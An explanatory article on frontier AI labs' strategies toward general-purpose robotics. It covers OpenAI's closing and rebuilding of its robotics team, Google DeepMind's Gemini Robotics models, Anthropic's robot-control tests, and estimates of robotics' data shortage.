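# Why frontier AI labs pursue or avoid general-purpose robotics

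## What is general-purpose robotics, and which AI labs work on it?

General-purpose robotics is work on robots that can do many different tasks in unfamiliar places, unlike machines built for one job. Several frontier labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available, now work on it, but they disagree about how far to go. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020 and now plans to build a humanoid. Google DeepMind trains models that control other companies' robots. Anthropic doesn't train robot models, but it measures how well its language models can operate a robot.

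### From a fixed motion to "clear the table"

An arm on a car assembly line typically repeats one motion that an engineer programmed. This works because each part arrives in the same place, the same way up, at the same point in the cycle. If the part is ten centimeters out of place, the gripper misses it. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that most robots still follow a program or a remote operator through narrow, repetitive sequences and cannot adapt to unpredictable surroundings.

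A robot told to "clear the table" in a kitchen it has never entered has to find the table and work out which things on it count as clutter. It should put the plates in the dishwasher, empty a half-full glass before loading it, and keep a phone away from the sink. A grip firm enough to lift a cast-iron pan will break the glass. Engineers can't program these motions in advance because they depend on what is on the table.

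Developers therefore test for generality by giving robots unfamiliar tasks and objects. In *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, Meares (2025) described Parada's team asking a two-armed research robot to do tasks it had not done before, with objects it had not seen. A humanoid piloted on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany falls between that kind of generality and a programmed arm. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate but did not disclose the number of trials, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A robot cannot pick from a jumbled bin with a fixed motion, but the pilot still involved only one task in one kind of place, which is much closer to assembly-line automation than to varied work in a home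 kitchen.

### How an instruction becomes movement

A modern system divides the work among layers that run at very different speeds.

The top layer is a planner, usually a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Given "clear the table" and a view of the kitchen, the planner produces steps such as "pick up the blue plate" and "put the plate in the dishwasher". After each step, it checks the camera images to see whether the step worked. Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada.

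Each step then goes to a robot policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into movements. For "pick up the blue plate", the policy takes the latest camera images and joint positions and outputs where the arm and fingers should go over the next moment. It repeats this with new images until the plate is in the hand. In one of Parada's examples, people asked a humanoid to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and set it down in the right place.

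What comes out of the policy is often only a target, and something still has to drive the motors toward it. That is the job of a fast controller, which reads the joint sensors and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second or more. A common version computes the turning force τ for each joint as

τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d v

where q* is the angle the policy wants, q is the angle the sensor reads, and v is the speed at which the joint is turning. The first term pulls harder the further the joint is from its target. The second acts as a brake, so that the arm does not overshoot and swing back. Engineers tune the constants K_p and K_d for the particular robot. Nothing in this layer depends on plates or kitchens.

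Labs with very capable language models don't simply let them drive a robot's joints, partly because the models are too slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Anthropic, estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Language models answering without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, so a robot that tripped would hit the floor well before the next command arrived. Even when the researchers paused the simulation while each model computed its answer, the models mostly failed when they had to set the joints themselves.

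### How developers build a robot policy

Many of the policies that frontier labs train are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model that has been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing data. Such a model can already distinguish a mug from a bowl and roughly predict where people keep them, but it has not learned to move them.

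The developers then train the network further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs the camera images o at each moment and the instruction ℓ with the action a that the robot took. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable by maximizing the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where π is the policy. In effect, the network learns to imitate whoever or whatever controlled the robot.

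A vision-language model produces words, but a robot arm is controlled with numbers. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, divided each component of a movement (the hand's shift along each axis, its rotation, the opening of the gripper) into 256 steps. Each step got its own token, the unit of text the model could already produce, so the model wrote out a movement as a short string of numbers. Many later VLAs attach a separate network that outputs smooth motion directly. With both methods, researchers hope that knowledge from the web carries over, so that a robot can pick up a toy dinosaur on request even if no dinosaur appears in its recordings.

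Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics model on Gemini 2.0, its general model at the time, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025). Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argued for this approach more generally in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital. He said that language models let people describe tasks to robots easily and come with strong vision networks, which gives robots a head start on generic tasks. His own team, by contrast, had earlier spent years on one specific problem.

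Many of the best recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, for instance with a headset or by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. This is slow, since an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, and it requires real robots and rooms to run them in. OpenAI runs data collection labs for its robotics program, and its job advertisement *Robotics Software Engineer* is for engineers to expand them.

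Simulation is a cheaper source of training data. Programmers simulate physics in software, where thousands of copies of a virtual robot practice in parallel by trial and error without damaging real hardware. But friction, soft materials and contact between surfaces are hard to model accurately, so a policy that works in the simulator may fail on a real robot.

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. It learns to do this from data, typically video, whereas an ordinary simulator computes its predictions from equations written by people. Shown a hand moving toward a glass at the edge of a table, a good world model predicts that the glass will fall. A robot can use such predictions to compare actions before it takes one, and developers can train or test policies inside the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, OpenAI's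 current robotics team grew out of its world simulation research program, which had also absorbed the team behind the video app Sora.

### Moravec's paradox

AI systems can do advanced mathematics, but clearing a table is still hard for them. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of it in his book *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

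Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into large parts of the human brain, where they work without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning evolved recently. It feels hard because people are not especially good at it, which also makes it easier for machines to catch up. A newer explanation, compatible with his, is that people have written down a great deal of their reasoning but almost none of their movements, so models that learn from existing data have much less to learn movement from.

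In 2026, AI systems' success in mathematics still contrasted with their difficulty controlling bodies. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). That same year, no language model that Berman and colleagues tested could get a simulated humanoid up off the floor, even once. The comparison is a little unfair, because those models had no robot training and control policies built for the task do much better. But dexterity lagged even in Google DeepMind's dedicated robot models, as Constantin noted in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026).

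### Where the labs stand

An AI lab's work on robotics can range from a few researchers with a borrowed robot dog to a factory, with four levels of commitment. At the first level, the lab does no robotics work. OpenAI was roughly at this level between 2020 and the end of 2024, apart from some investments in robot companies. At the second, the lab tests its general models on robots or writes software that connects them to machines, but trains nothing specifically for movement. The third level, training robot models, is a larger step because it takes robots, operators, recordings and a share of the lab's computing power. At the fourth, the lab also builds robot bodies, which requires motors, hands, suppliers and eventually a production line. Most of this work is new to an AI lab.

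Anthropic evaluates models on physical tasks and develops ways to connect them to equipment. Berman and colleagues gave safety as a reason for their tests, since a model that can move objects reliably can also do physical harm. In August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a framework for connecting language models to equipment such as microscopes and robot arms. Anthropic expects it to cut the time needed to connect a device from weeks or months to hours or minutes, Forlini reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026). Neither the safety concern nor the expected time savings explain why Anthropic trains no robot models of its own.

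Google DeepMind trains robot models, while partners such as Apptronik, which made the humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, build the bodies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* product page offers an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". Building one depends on transferring skills between bodies with little new data, and Parada reported that the smallest of the company's VLAs can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples.

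OpenAI is harder to place because it intends to work at the highest level but has not yet shown anything that would put it there. It trains robot models, and in October 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that it would build a humanoid and indicated that a demonstration could come in 2027. He argued that a robot with a human shape can use doors, tools and keyboards as they are, because they suit human bodies. Gulf Times' *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026) also listed openings at the company in motor design, actuators and manufacturing, which suggests that it is acting on the plan. *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, from the trade site Humanoid.guide, reported that the company had not disclosed a design, a first use or who would do the final assembly.

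Elon Musk's SpaceXAI trains frontier language models, while his carmaker, Tesla, develops the humanoid robot Optimus. The table gives each lab's position in December 2026, except for Meta and the Chinese labs, whose entries are based on announcements from 2025.

| Lab | Trains robot models | Builds robot bodies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with a team rebuilt since January 2025 | Planned | Progress toward AGI; robots that help build infrastructure, later personal robots |
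| Google DeepMind | Yes, the Gemini Robotics family | No, partners do | "AGI in the physical world" |
| Anthropic | No, it tests and connects language models | No | Safety; automating laboratories and factories |
| SpaceXAI with Tesla | Tesla does, for Optimus | Tesla does | Musk expects Optimus to make up most of Tesla's value |
| Meta | Yes, including world models for robots | Prototypes | Software that other robot makers can license |
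| Leading Chinese labs | ByteDance and Alibaba do | Mostly left to robot makers | Alibaba's Qwen team: AI agents should move into the physical world |

Two of the stated reasons mention AGI, artificial general intelligence, which means AI that matches people across most tasks. Definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. In his interview with Fortune, Altman accepted a definition under which AI outperforms people at most economically viable work, but added that many people use very different ones. Much of that work involves lifting, fixing and cleaning things, so his definition, read literally, seems to leave room for robots. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, leaves physical tasks out of its definition. A lab needs robotics to reach AGI only if its definition includes physical tasks. Otherwise, it can treat robots as one application among many.

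The first dispute behind the table is whether a model has to act in the physical world to become generally intelligent, or can get there on text, images and code. Agreeing on definitions would not settle it. In 2020 OpenAI reasoned that it would reach general AI faster without robots, but it now describes its robotics team as part of the push toward AGI. Another dispute is whether AI that works only through a screen could transform the economy by speeding up research and office work, or would be limited by jobs that require manual labor.

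The last question is whether to start now. Someone who believes that robots matter enormously may still want to wait if better general models will soon make robotics easier. "We started robots too early," Altman said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), recalling "bad simulators and breaking tendons" that distracted OpenAI from its other work. He has since decided that it is time, while Anthropic, whose models are similarly strong, has so far only tested its models on robotics tasks and connected them to robots.

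## Why did OpenAI close its robotics team in 2020 and rebuild it from 2025?

OpenAI closed its first robotics team in October 2020 because it had too little robot data and expected to reach AGI sooner with models that learn from text. It started hiring roboticists again in January 2025, and in 2026 it said it would build a humanoid. In November 2026, it dissolved its separate robotics team for a second time, but said it did so to speed up the work. Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) that the researchers joined the company's main research group because general models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control robots directly.

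OpenAI planned to work on robots almost from the start. A 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026). Language models were not yet the company's main work, and it saw robots and games as possible routes to general intelligence. The robotics team wanted to teach skills in simulation, where practice costs less, and then transfer them to real machines. By 2018 it had a robot hand, Dactyl, that could turn a block to a requested orientation, and a year later the team tested the hand on a Rubik's Cube.

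### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to control a five-fingered hand with 20 powered joints. Ordinary puzzle software worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to move the fingers. It needed two kinds of move, a quarter turn of the top face and a flip of the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

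OpenAI trained the network with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The network gained points as the cube came closer to the position the next move required, gained 5 more for completing the move, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. On the real hand, the network chose a new adjustment for every joint 12.5 times a second.

All of this practice took place in simulation, and no simulator gets a Rubik's Cube quite right, because the pieces flex, rub and snap into place. The researchers matched these forces only roughly. Instead they used domain randomization, which means training in many versions of the simulator with different friction, gravity, cube sizes and so on. If a policy can cope with all of them, the real world may be just one more version. In the earlier work with the block, people had set the range of each parameter by hand,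 which took months of tuning. The new method, automatic domain randomization, widened the ranges as the policy improved:

1. Begin with a single simulated world whose settings match measurements of the real hand. Each parameter i has a lower limit L_i and an upper limit H_i, which are equal at this point.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at one of its limits. Draw the other parameters at random from between their own limits.
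3. Let the policy attempt the task in that world and record how many moves it completes.
4. After enough attempts at the same limit, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the limit back in.
5. Keep repeating this while the policy trains on worlds drawn from the current ranges.

With d parameters, the researchers measured the variety of the training worlds as

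(1/d) Σ log(H_i − L_i)

which is the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges. By the end, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real figure is about 9.8), and the cube weighed anywhere from 36 to 158 grams.

More variety in training led to better results on the real hand. The comparison is clearest on the simpler block task, which is scored by the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50. A policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 2.7. One trained for the same time with automatically set ranges averaged 13.3, and the longest and largest run reached 32.

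The policy also had a memory, which it used to adjust to its environment. In simulation, a flip of the cube eventually took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip of a trial. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the policy slowed down and had to adjust again. After the policy had handled a cube for a while, the researchers could usually tell from its memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, even though nobody had programmed it to estimate size.

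Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In the final test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. The table shows how many of ten trials on the real hand succeeded.

| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Half scramble (15 face turns) | Full scramble (26 face turns) |
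|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 6 | 2 |
| Same policy as above | Cameras only | 2 | 0 |

The full scramble was harder than most real puzzles because it required 26 quarter turns, the most that any position can need. The policy solved it in two of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It achieved its best results only with a special cube that transmitted the angles of its own faces. It kept making moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but they did not measure how often it did so.

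The hardware was also a problem. The hand's tendons wore out, so Akkaya and colleagues changed the wrist, which made one tendon last more than three times as long. But hardware changes could also make a working policy much worse. When they ran the old block policy on the updated hand, its average fell from 18.8 turns in a row to 4, presumably because the hand and the simulator had both changed since the policy was trained.

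Some roboticists thought all this learning was unnecessary. In a comment under Oitzman's *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021), Oliver Brock linked to videos of a robot that he said did similar manipulation with no learning or data. His criticism is fair if the goal is to turn a cube. But OpenAI wanted a general method, and for that goal the bigger weakness was that each policy could do only the task it had trained on.

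### Why OpenAI stopped

The team's closure became public in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI cofounder who had led the team, mentioned it on the Weights & Biases podcast *What could make AI conscious?* He had disbanded the team himself and called the decision hard. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that OpenAI had made the decision in October 2020.

Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data that the robots generated themselves. But OpenAI was making fast progress in every field where plenty of data already existed, and robotics had no such supply. Zaremba had come to believe that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", where the 100 is best read as "a great deal" because he was not citing a measurement. A language model can learn things useful for many tasks from text that people have already written,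 whereas OpenAI's robot hand had to generate all its own training data and learned only to turn a cube.

Zaremba also thought that robotics had too many unsolved problems at once, and he preferred fields with only one or two. Each additional problem lowers the odds of success. If a project depends on three independent problems, and each has an even chance of being solved in time, the project has a one in eight chance. Language models in 2020 mostly needed more data and computing power, and OpenAI knew how to get both.

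He still believed in the team's approach and did not think the robotics work had failed. He said that if OpenAI had been a robotics company, it would probably have continued the work. But its mission was to build AGI, and he thought some components were missing for that. His argument was about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same people, money and compute. Someone can accept it and still think that robots are feasible and important.

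OpenAI's spokesperson gave a slightly different reason, saying that reinforcement learning with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers as the reward, was producing faster progress than robotics was. Altman's more recent account is closer to Zaremba's. In a July 2026 interview that 茄子 summarized in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said OpenAI gave up robots when it started on GPT-3, and compared this with its decision to drop Sora for coding agents.

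VentureBeat suspected that money played a part. Robotics is expensive, other robot companies had closed or changed hands, and Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, was turning the lab's language models into products. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Zaremba never mentioned cost on the podcast. By 2020 language models looked better than robots both as research and as a business, so both explanations favored the same decision.

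ChatGPT's success two years later makes the decision look right by OpenAI's own standard, but nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-3 or ChatGPT would have come later if a small group had stayed on robots. The team's robotic hand had used the same training software as OpenAI Five, the company's system for playing the video game Dota 2, so some of the team's skills probably carried over easily to other projects.

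### Had Zaremba's conditions changed by 2025?

Zaremba saw two ways robotics might take off. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of data, or video models might become as powerful as text models already were, which would make it much easier to train them to handle objects. But he expected such video models to be huge and therefore difficult to run in real time.

OpenAI started by collecting data. In February 2025 it began setting up a lab in San Francisco where people teleoperate robot arms to record examples. According to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which drew on a Business Insider investigation, by January 2026 the lab had grown more than fourfold and had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts, and OpenAI was planning a second lab.

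This is very close to what Zaremba had recommended. When the podcast host asked how he would run a robotics company, he said he would look for a big market where the movements were not too complicated, hire plenty of people to operate robots, collect a million trajectories (recordings of single attempts at a task) and train a model to imitate them. He thought people were too excited about reinforcement learning and too reluctant to use this simpler method.

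Recording a million trajectories is no longer unrealistic. If 100 people each recorded one-minute trajectories for four hours a day, they would reach a million in about six weeks. OpenAI made robot data less scarce by paying people to record it, which isn't the "natural" source of data that Zaremba hoped for. Recordings on this scale may still not be nearly enough for a general robot.

Zaremba worried about how much computing video would require. A single word carries a lot of information in a few bits, while ten frames of 300 by 300 pixels contain 900,000 pixels, most of which are of little use to a robot. Video models have improved greatly since 2021, and for a while OpenAI expected to build its robots on them. A company spokesperson told Shao that at the start of 2026 OpenAI's researchers assumed the best route was to build on models such as Sora, which had to learn something about how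 the physical world works to make realistic videos.

Within the year OpenAI had changed its mind. It shut down Sora, and in April its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that they could go all the way to AGI. By November OpenAI was applying its general models directly to robots. 宋 reported that it had skipped distilling an internal video model, which would have meant training another model on the video model's outputs. Good video models did arrive, roughly as Zaremba had hoped, but OpenAI now thinks it may not need a separate one for robots. GPT-6 Astra isn't purely a text model, since it can also interpret images, which a robot needs to do.

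Running large models in real time is still a problem. The network that turned the cube made 12.5 decisions a second, about thirty times as many as the fastest language models made in Anthropic's tests of robot control. A separate policy can handle the fast movements instead, but training it still requires robot data or a good simulator.

OpenAI met one of Zaremba's conditions by spending money, started to rely on another and then found a possible shortcut, and worked around the last. The biggest change, which he did not list, is in pretraining. It was a reason to leave robotics in 2021, because robots had nothing comparable to pretrain on, but it has since become a reason to return, because developers can now start a robot policy from a pretrained vision-language model. Bob McGrew, who argues for this approach, co-wrote the Rubik's Cube paper.

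### From infrastructure robots to a humanoid

Reports differ on when the new team began. Shao dates it to 2024, when OpenAI agreed to develop models with the humanoid robot maker Figure. The in-house effort became visible in January 2025, when OpenAI started advertising robotics jobs. Figure ended the partnership a month later.

Altman announced OpenAI Robotics under that name around the end of May 2026, with 19 open positions. According to The Decoder, the plan was to start with robots that help build infrastructure and move on to personal robots later. That order makes sense because OpenAI needs many data centers, so it would be its own first customer, and because data centers vary less than kitchens. It also fits Zaremba's advice to begin with a large market and fairly simple movements.

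The humanoid came up in three interviews over the following months, which later coverage tends to conflate. The earliest was with TIME. Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), published on August 26, included humanoid robots among OpenAI's plans, and Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* reported that the company would "definitely" make them. Altman also told TIME that he thought everyone should eventually have a personal robot. The humanoid was one of many hardware plans, and eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* also mentioned custom chips, data centers, consumer devices and possibly brain-computer interfaces.

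Altman gave the second interview for the first episode of Heath's own podcast, Sources, which the show's *Trailer* announced for September 1. Humanoid.guide reported that when asked whether OpenAI was working on humanoids or on machines for data centers, Altman answered "Both" and added that there would be robots of other shapes. Heath conducted both interviews, and they came out within a week of each other, so they are better treated as one statement.

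On September 13, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Глава OpenAI анонсировал презентацию человекоподобного робота в 2027 году* (2026) that OpenAI planned to demonstrate a humanoid robot in 2027. Most English-language coverage of the date came in October, after Altman had spoken to Fortune. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) treated the date as a new announcement, although by then the humanoid plan was nearly two months old and the date was at least a month old. The October coverage added some detail. Altman said that a robot's "brain" is harder to make than its body, according to Parvez in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026). גינזבורג (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* that the robots would probably work in factories and data centers first, and perhaps in homes later.

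Altman has promised a demonstration for 2027, which is much easier to deliver than a product. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand was a famous demonstration in 2019, but it completed the full scramble in only two of ten trials.

### What OpenAI says it wants, and what others suspect

OpenAI's stated reasons for returning to robotics (progress toward AGI, physical work such as building infrastructure, and personal robots) don't all require the same program. A company that only wanted to build data centers faster could buy specialized machines instead of developing a humanoid. Personal robots would have to work in unfamiliar homes, which is a far harder problem, and they would bring in income much later. Progress toward AGI is the hardest reason to assess because it was also the reason for leaving. The decisions to leave and return can both be right only if something has changed since 2020, most likely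 the pretrained models and the lab full of data collectors.

Outsiders have suggested another motive for building the robot's body as well as its software. Mossalgue argued that making its own hardware could give OpenAI more control over its training data. Companies that sell robots can learn from their robots' daily work if customers agree, while a company that supplies only the software may depend on its partners for that data. Figure's departure showed how quickly a partner can leave. OpenAI has not given this as a reason, and it doesn't need its own humanoid to control the data it collects now, because it already decides what its workers in San Francisco record. The argument will be much stronger once thousands of robots are in use, but OpenAI hasn't shown one yet.

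### The second closure

The reorganization in November 2026 came with little warning. OpenAI had reserved a booth at CoRL, a leading robot-learning conference in Austin, but Shao found it empty. 凤凰网科技 reported that the company was still advertising robotics jobs in September, with base salaries of up to about $500,000.

The robotics researchers now report to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while the applied robotics and hardware teams have joined a larger product organization under Brockman. 宋 wrote that the team lasted 166 days, but that counts only from the announcement in May, and the data lab had existed for more than a year by then.

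Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that he read the change as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more application of a general model, like writing code or reviewing contracts. There is some evidence for this in a simulated object-handling test by the chipmaker Nvidia, where an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for specialized robot policies. 宋 noted that the higher figure depended on a setup with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that the model scored 66.3% when it generated its output directly. That score is still well above that of the specialized policies.

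Simulations leave out much of what makes robotics hard. When OpenAI trained its robot hand, the policy with manually set ranges did well on the block task in simulation but failed on the real hand. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, objected that running a large model in a distant data center adds delays and connection failures that are unacceptable in a factory. He also cited the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who pointed out that companies with robots on factory floors collect site-specific data that no general dataset contains. Neither objection rules out using general models as planners, but they suggest that OpenAI will still need people who understand motors, sensors and fast control, and it has kept its hardware staff.

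Money is a more plausible motive this time than it was in 2020. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it is preparing for a possible stock market listing, and Altman had already told staff to give up "side quests". Shao reported this pressure alongside the company's technical explanation, and both could easily be true.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020 and again in 2026, for different reasons. In 2020, robotics and language models needed the same researchers, and OpenAI chose language models. In 2026, the company expects work on its general models to improve its robots too, so a separate research team would mostly duplicate effort. If that is wrong, and robots turn out to need years of specialized research, OpenAI will have scattered the people best placed to do it. The company says it remains committed to general-purpose robots, and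 it is still aiming for the 2027 demonstration. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, answered skeptics on X by pointing out that the company had 15 robotics jobs open. At the time, it was advertising more than 800 jobs in all.

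## How short of data is robotics, and can the gap be closed?

Robotics has far less training data than language modeling, but nobody knows how much it needs. Lack of data was Wojciech Zaremba's main reason for disbanding OpenAI's robotics team in 2020. The largest collections have since passed a million hours, mostly because companies began recording people doing ordinary tasks instead of operating robots. Roboticists disagree about how much a robot can learn from such recordings.

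### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of teleoperated robots he knew of came to about one year.

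Goldberg took the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of the robotics startup Physical Intelligence and did not print the factors, but ordinary values give nearly the same answer. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, put the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumed 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Starting from 20 trillion tokens:

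1. Dividing by 1.3 tokens per word gives about 15.4 trillion words.
2. Dividing by 300 words a minute gives about 51 billion minutes, or 855 million hours.
3. Dividing by the 8,766 hours in a year gives about 97,500 years of reading day and night.

There are about 877 million hours in 100,000 years. Suppose a lab employs 100 people to operate robots, roughly as many as OpenAI had in San Francisco in January 2026, and each of them records six useful hours a day, 250 days a year. They would produce 150,000 hours a year, so recording 877 million hours would take them about 5,800 years.

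That assumes the workforce never grows. About 58,000 operators could collect the data in ten years. At an assumed $30 for each useful hour, their labor would cost about $26 billion. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a low-cost two-armed station at about $20,000, so one for each operator would add a little over $1 billion. The total is about two and a half times OpenAI's reported operating loss for the third quarter of 2026. No robotics startup could pay that, but a frontier lab might if it were sure of the result.

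The target also depends on the language model used for comparison. According to Potter, GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The same conversion gives roughly 1,500 years, or 13 million hours. OpenAI gave up robots to pursue GPT-3, so a robot model of similar quality would be well worth having.

### What is an hour of robot data worth?

The calculation treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot motion as equally useful. This is probably wrong, though it isn't clear whether it overstates or understates the gap. Wu (2026), in *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose*, argued that the gap may be even larger. People abstract when they write something down, whereas a robot recording is mostly raw physical detail that a model can't readily use. On the other hand, a camera takes in far more information each second than a reader does.

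The article *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, in the newsletter It Can Think, assumes one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second, because much of what a robot sees is redundant. An hour of robot data then holds 36,000 useful tokens, not far from the 23,400 that a person reads in an hour. But the article also notes that models turn each image into hundreds of tokens. If 200 of them were useful, collecting 20 trillion useful tokens would take 2.8 million hours of robot data instead of 556 million.

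The newsletter It Can Think was more optimistic than Goldberg about closing the gap. It estimated that one robot would need 70,000 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, assuming it was idle or doing nothing useful most of the time. A thousand robots would need 70 years. Adding ten hours of simulation for every hour of robot data would cut that by about a factor of ten, and human video would cut it by another ten, to about eight months. The eight-month figure holds only if each kind of data adds information the others don't, which the newsletter admitted may not be the case.

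Another problem with counting hours is that variety in tasks, objects and rooms matters at least as much. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg cofounded, has collected 22 years of data from machines that sort packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but it wouldn't produce a general-purpose robot because the machines do much the same thing all day.

### Teleoperation

Teleoperation produces the cleanest data, since each recording contains the movements of the robot that will use it. It is also the hardest source to expand. DROID, a public dataset, took 50 people 12 months to collect and contains 350 hours of recordings, according to Ma and colleagues. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, so they move clumsily, and Potter understood that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

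Companies are buying data in bulk anyway. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year, though not all of it by teleoperation.

More data makes robots better at tasks they have not practiced. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained separate models on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data and tested them on unfamiliar tasks. Success rates were 17.1%, 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%, with no sign of leveling off. The experiment did not hold computing power constant, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training. The paper also reports signs of transfer between robots. One robot had only 1.2 hours of its own data on flipping objects but flipped them in 20% of attempts.

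### Handheld and wearable recorders

People can record useful data without a robot if they work with a gripper that resembles a robot's. Cameras and sensors on the device record its surroundings and movements, and a robot with a similar gripper can then copy the movements. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how the startup Generalist AI relies on wearable pincers that it calls "data hands". People wearing them can work at close to normal speed and still feel what they are holding.

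In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and said robotics was "no longer limited by data". By Goldberg's measure that was premature, because at 10,000 hours a week it would take about 1,700 years to reach his total. Generalist based its claim on an experiment in which it pretrained models on different amounts of data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error in predicting the next action on all 16. It also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

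Model size also mattered, since models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Some earlier robot projects may have seemed short of useful data when their models were too small to benefit from more.

GEN-1, released in April 2026, was pretrained on more than half a million hours of data. Generalist compared it with earlier models on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. A model with no pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data, and it then needed only about an hour of robot data per task. The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearer evidence for pretraining, because the two models are of the same kind, one without pretraining and one with it. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the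 model, so data alone doesn't explain the rise to 99%.

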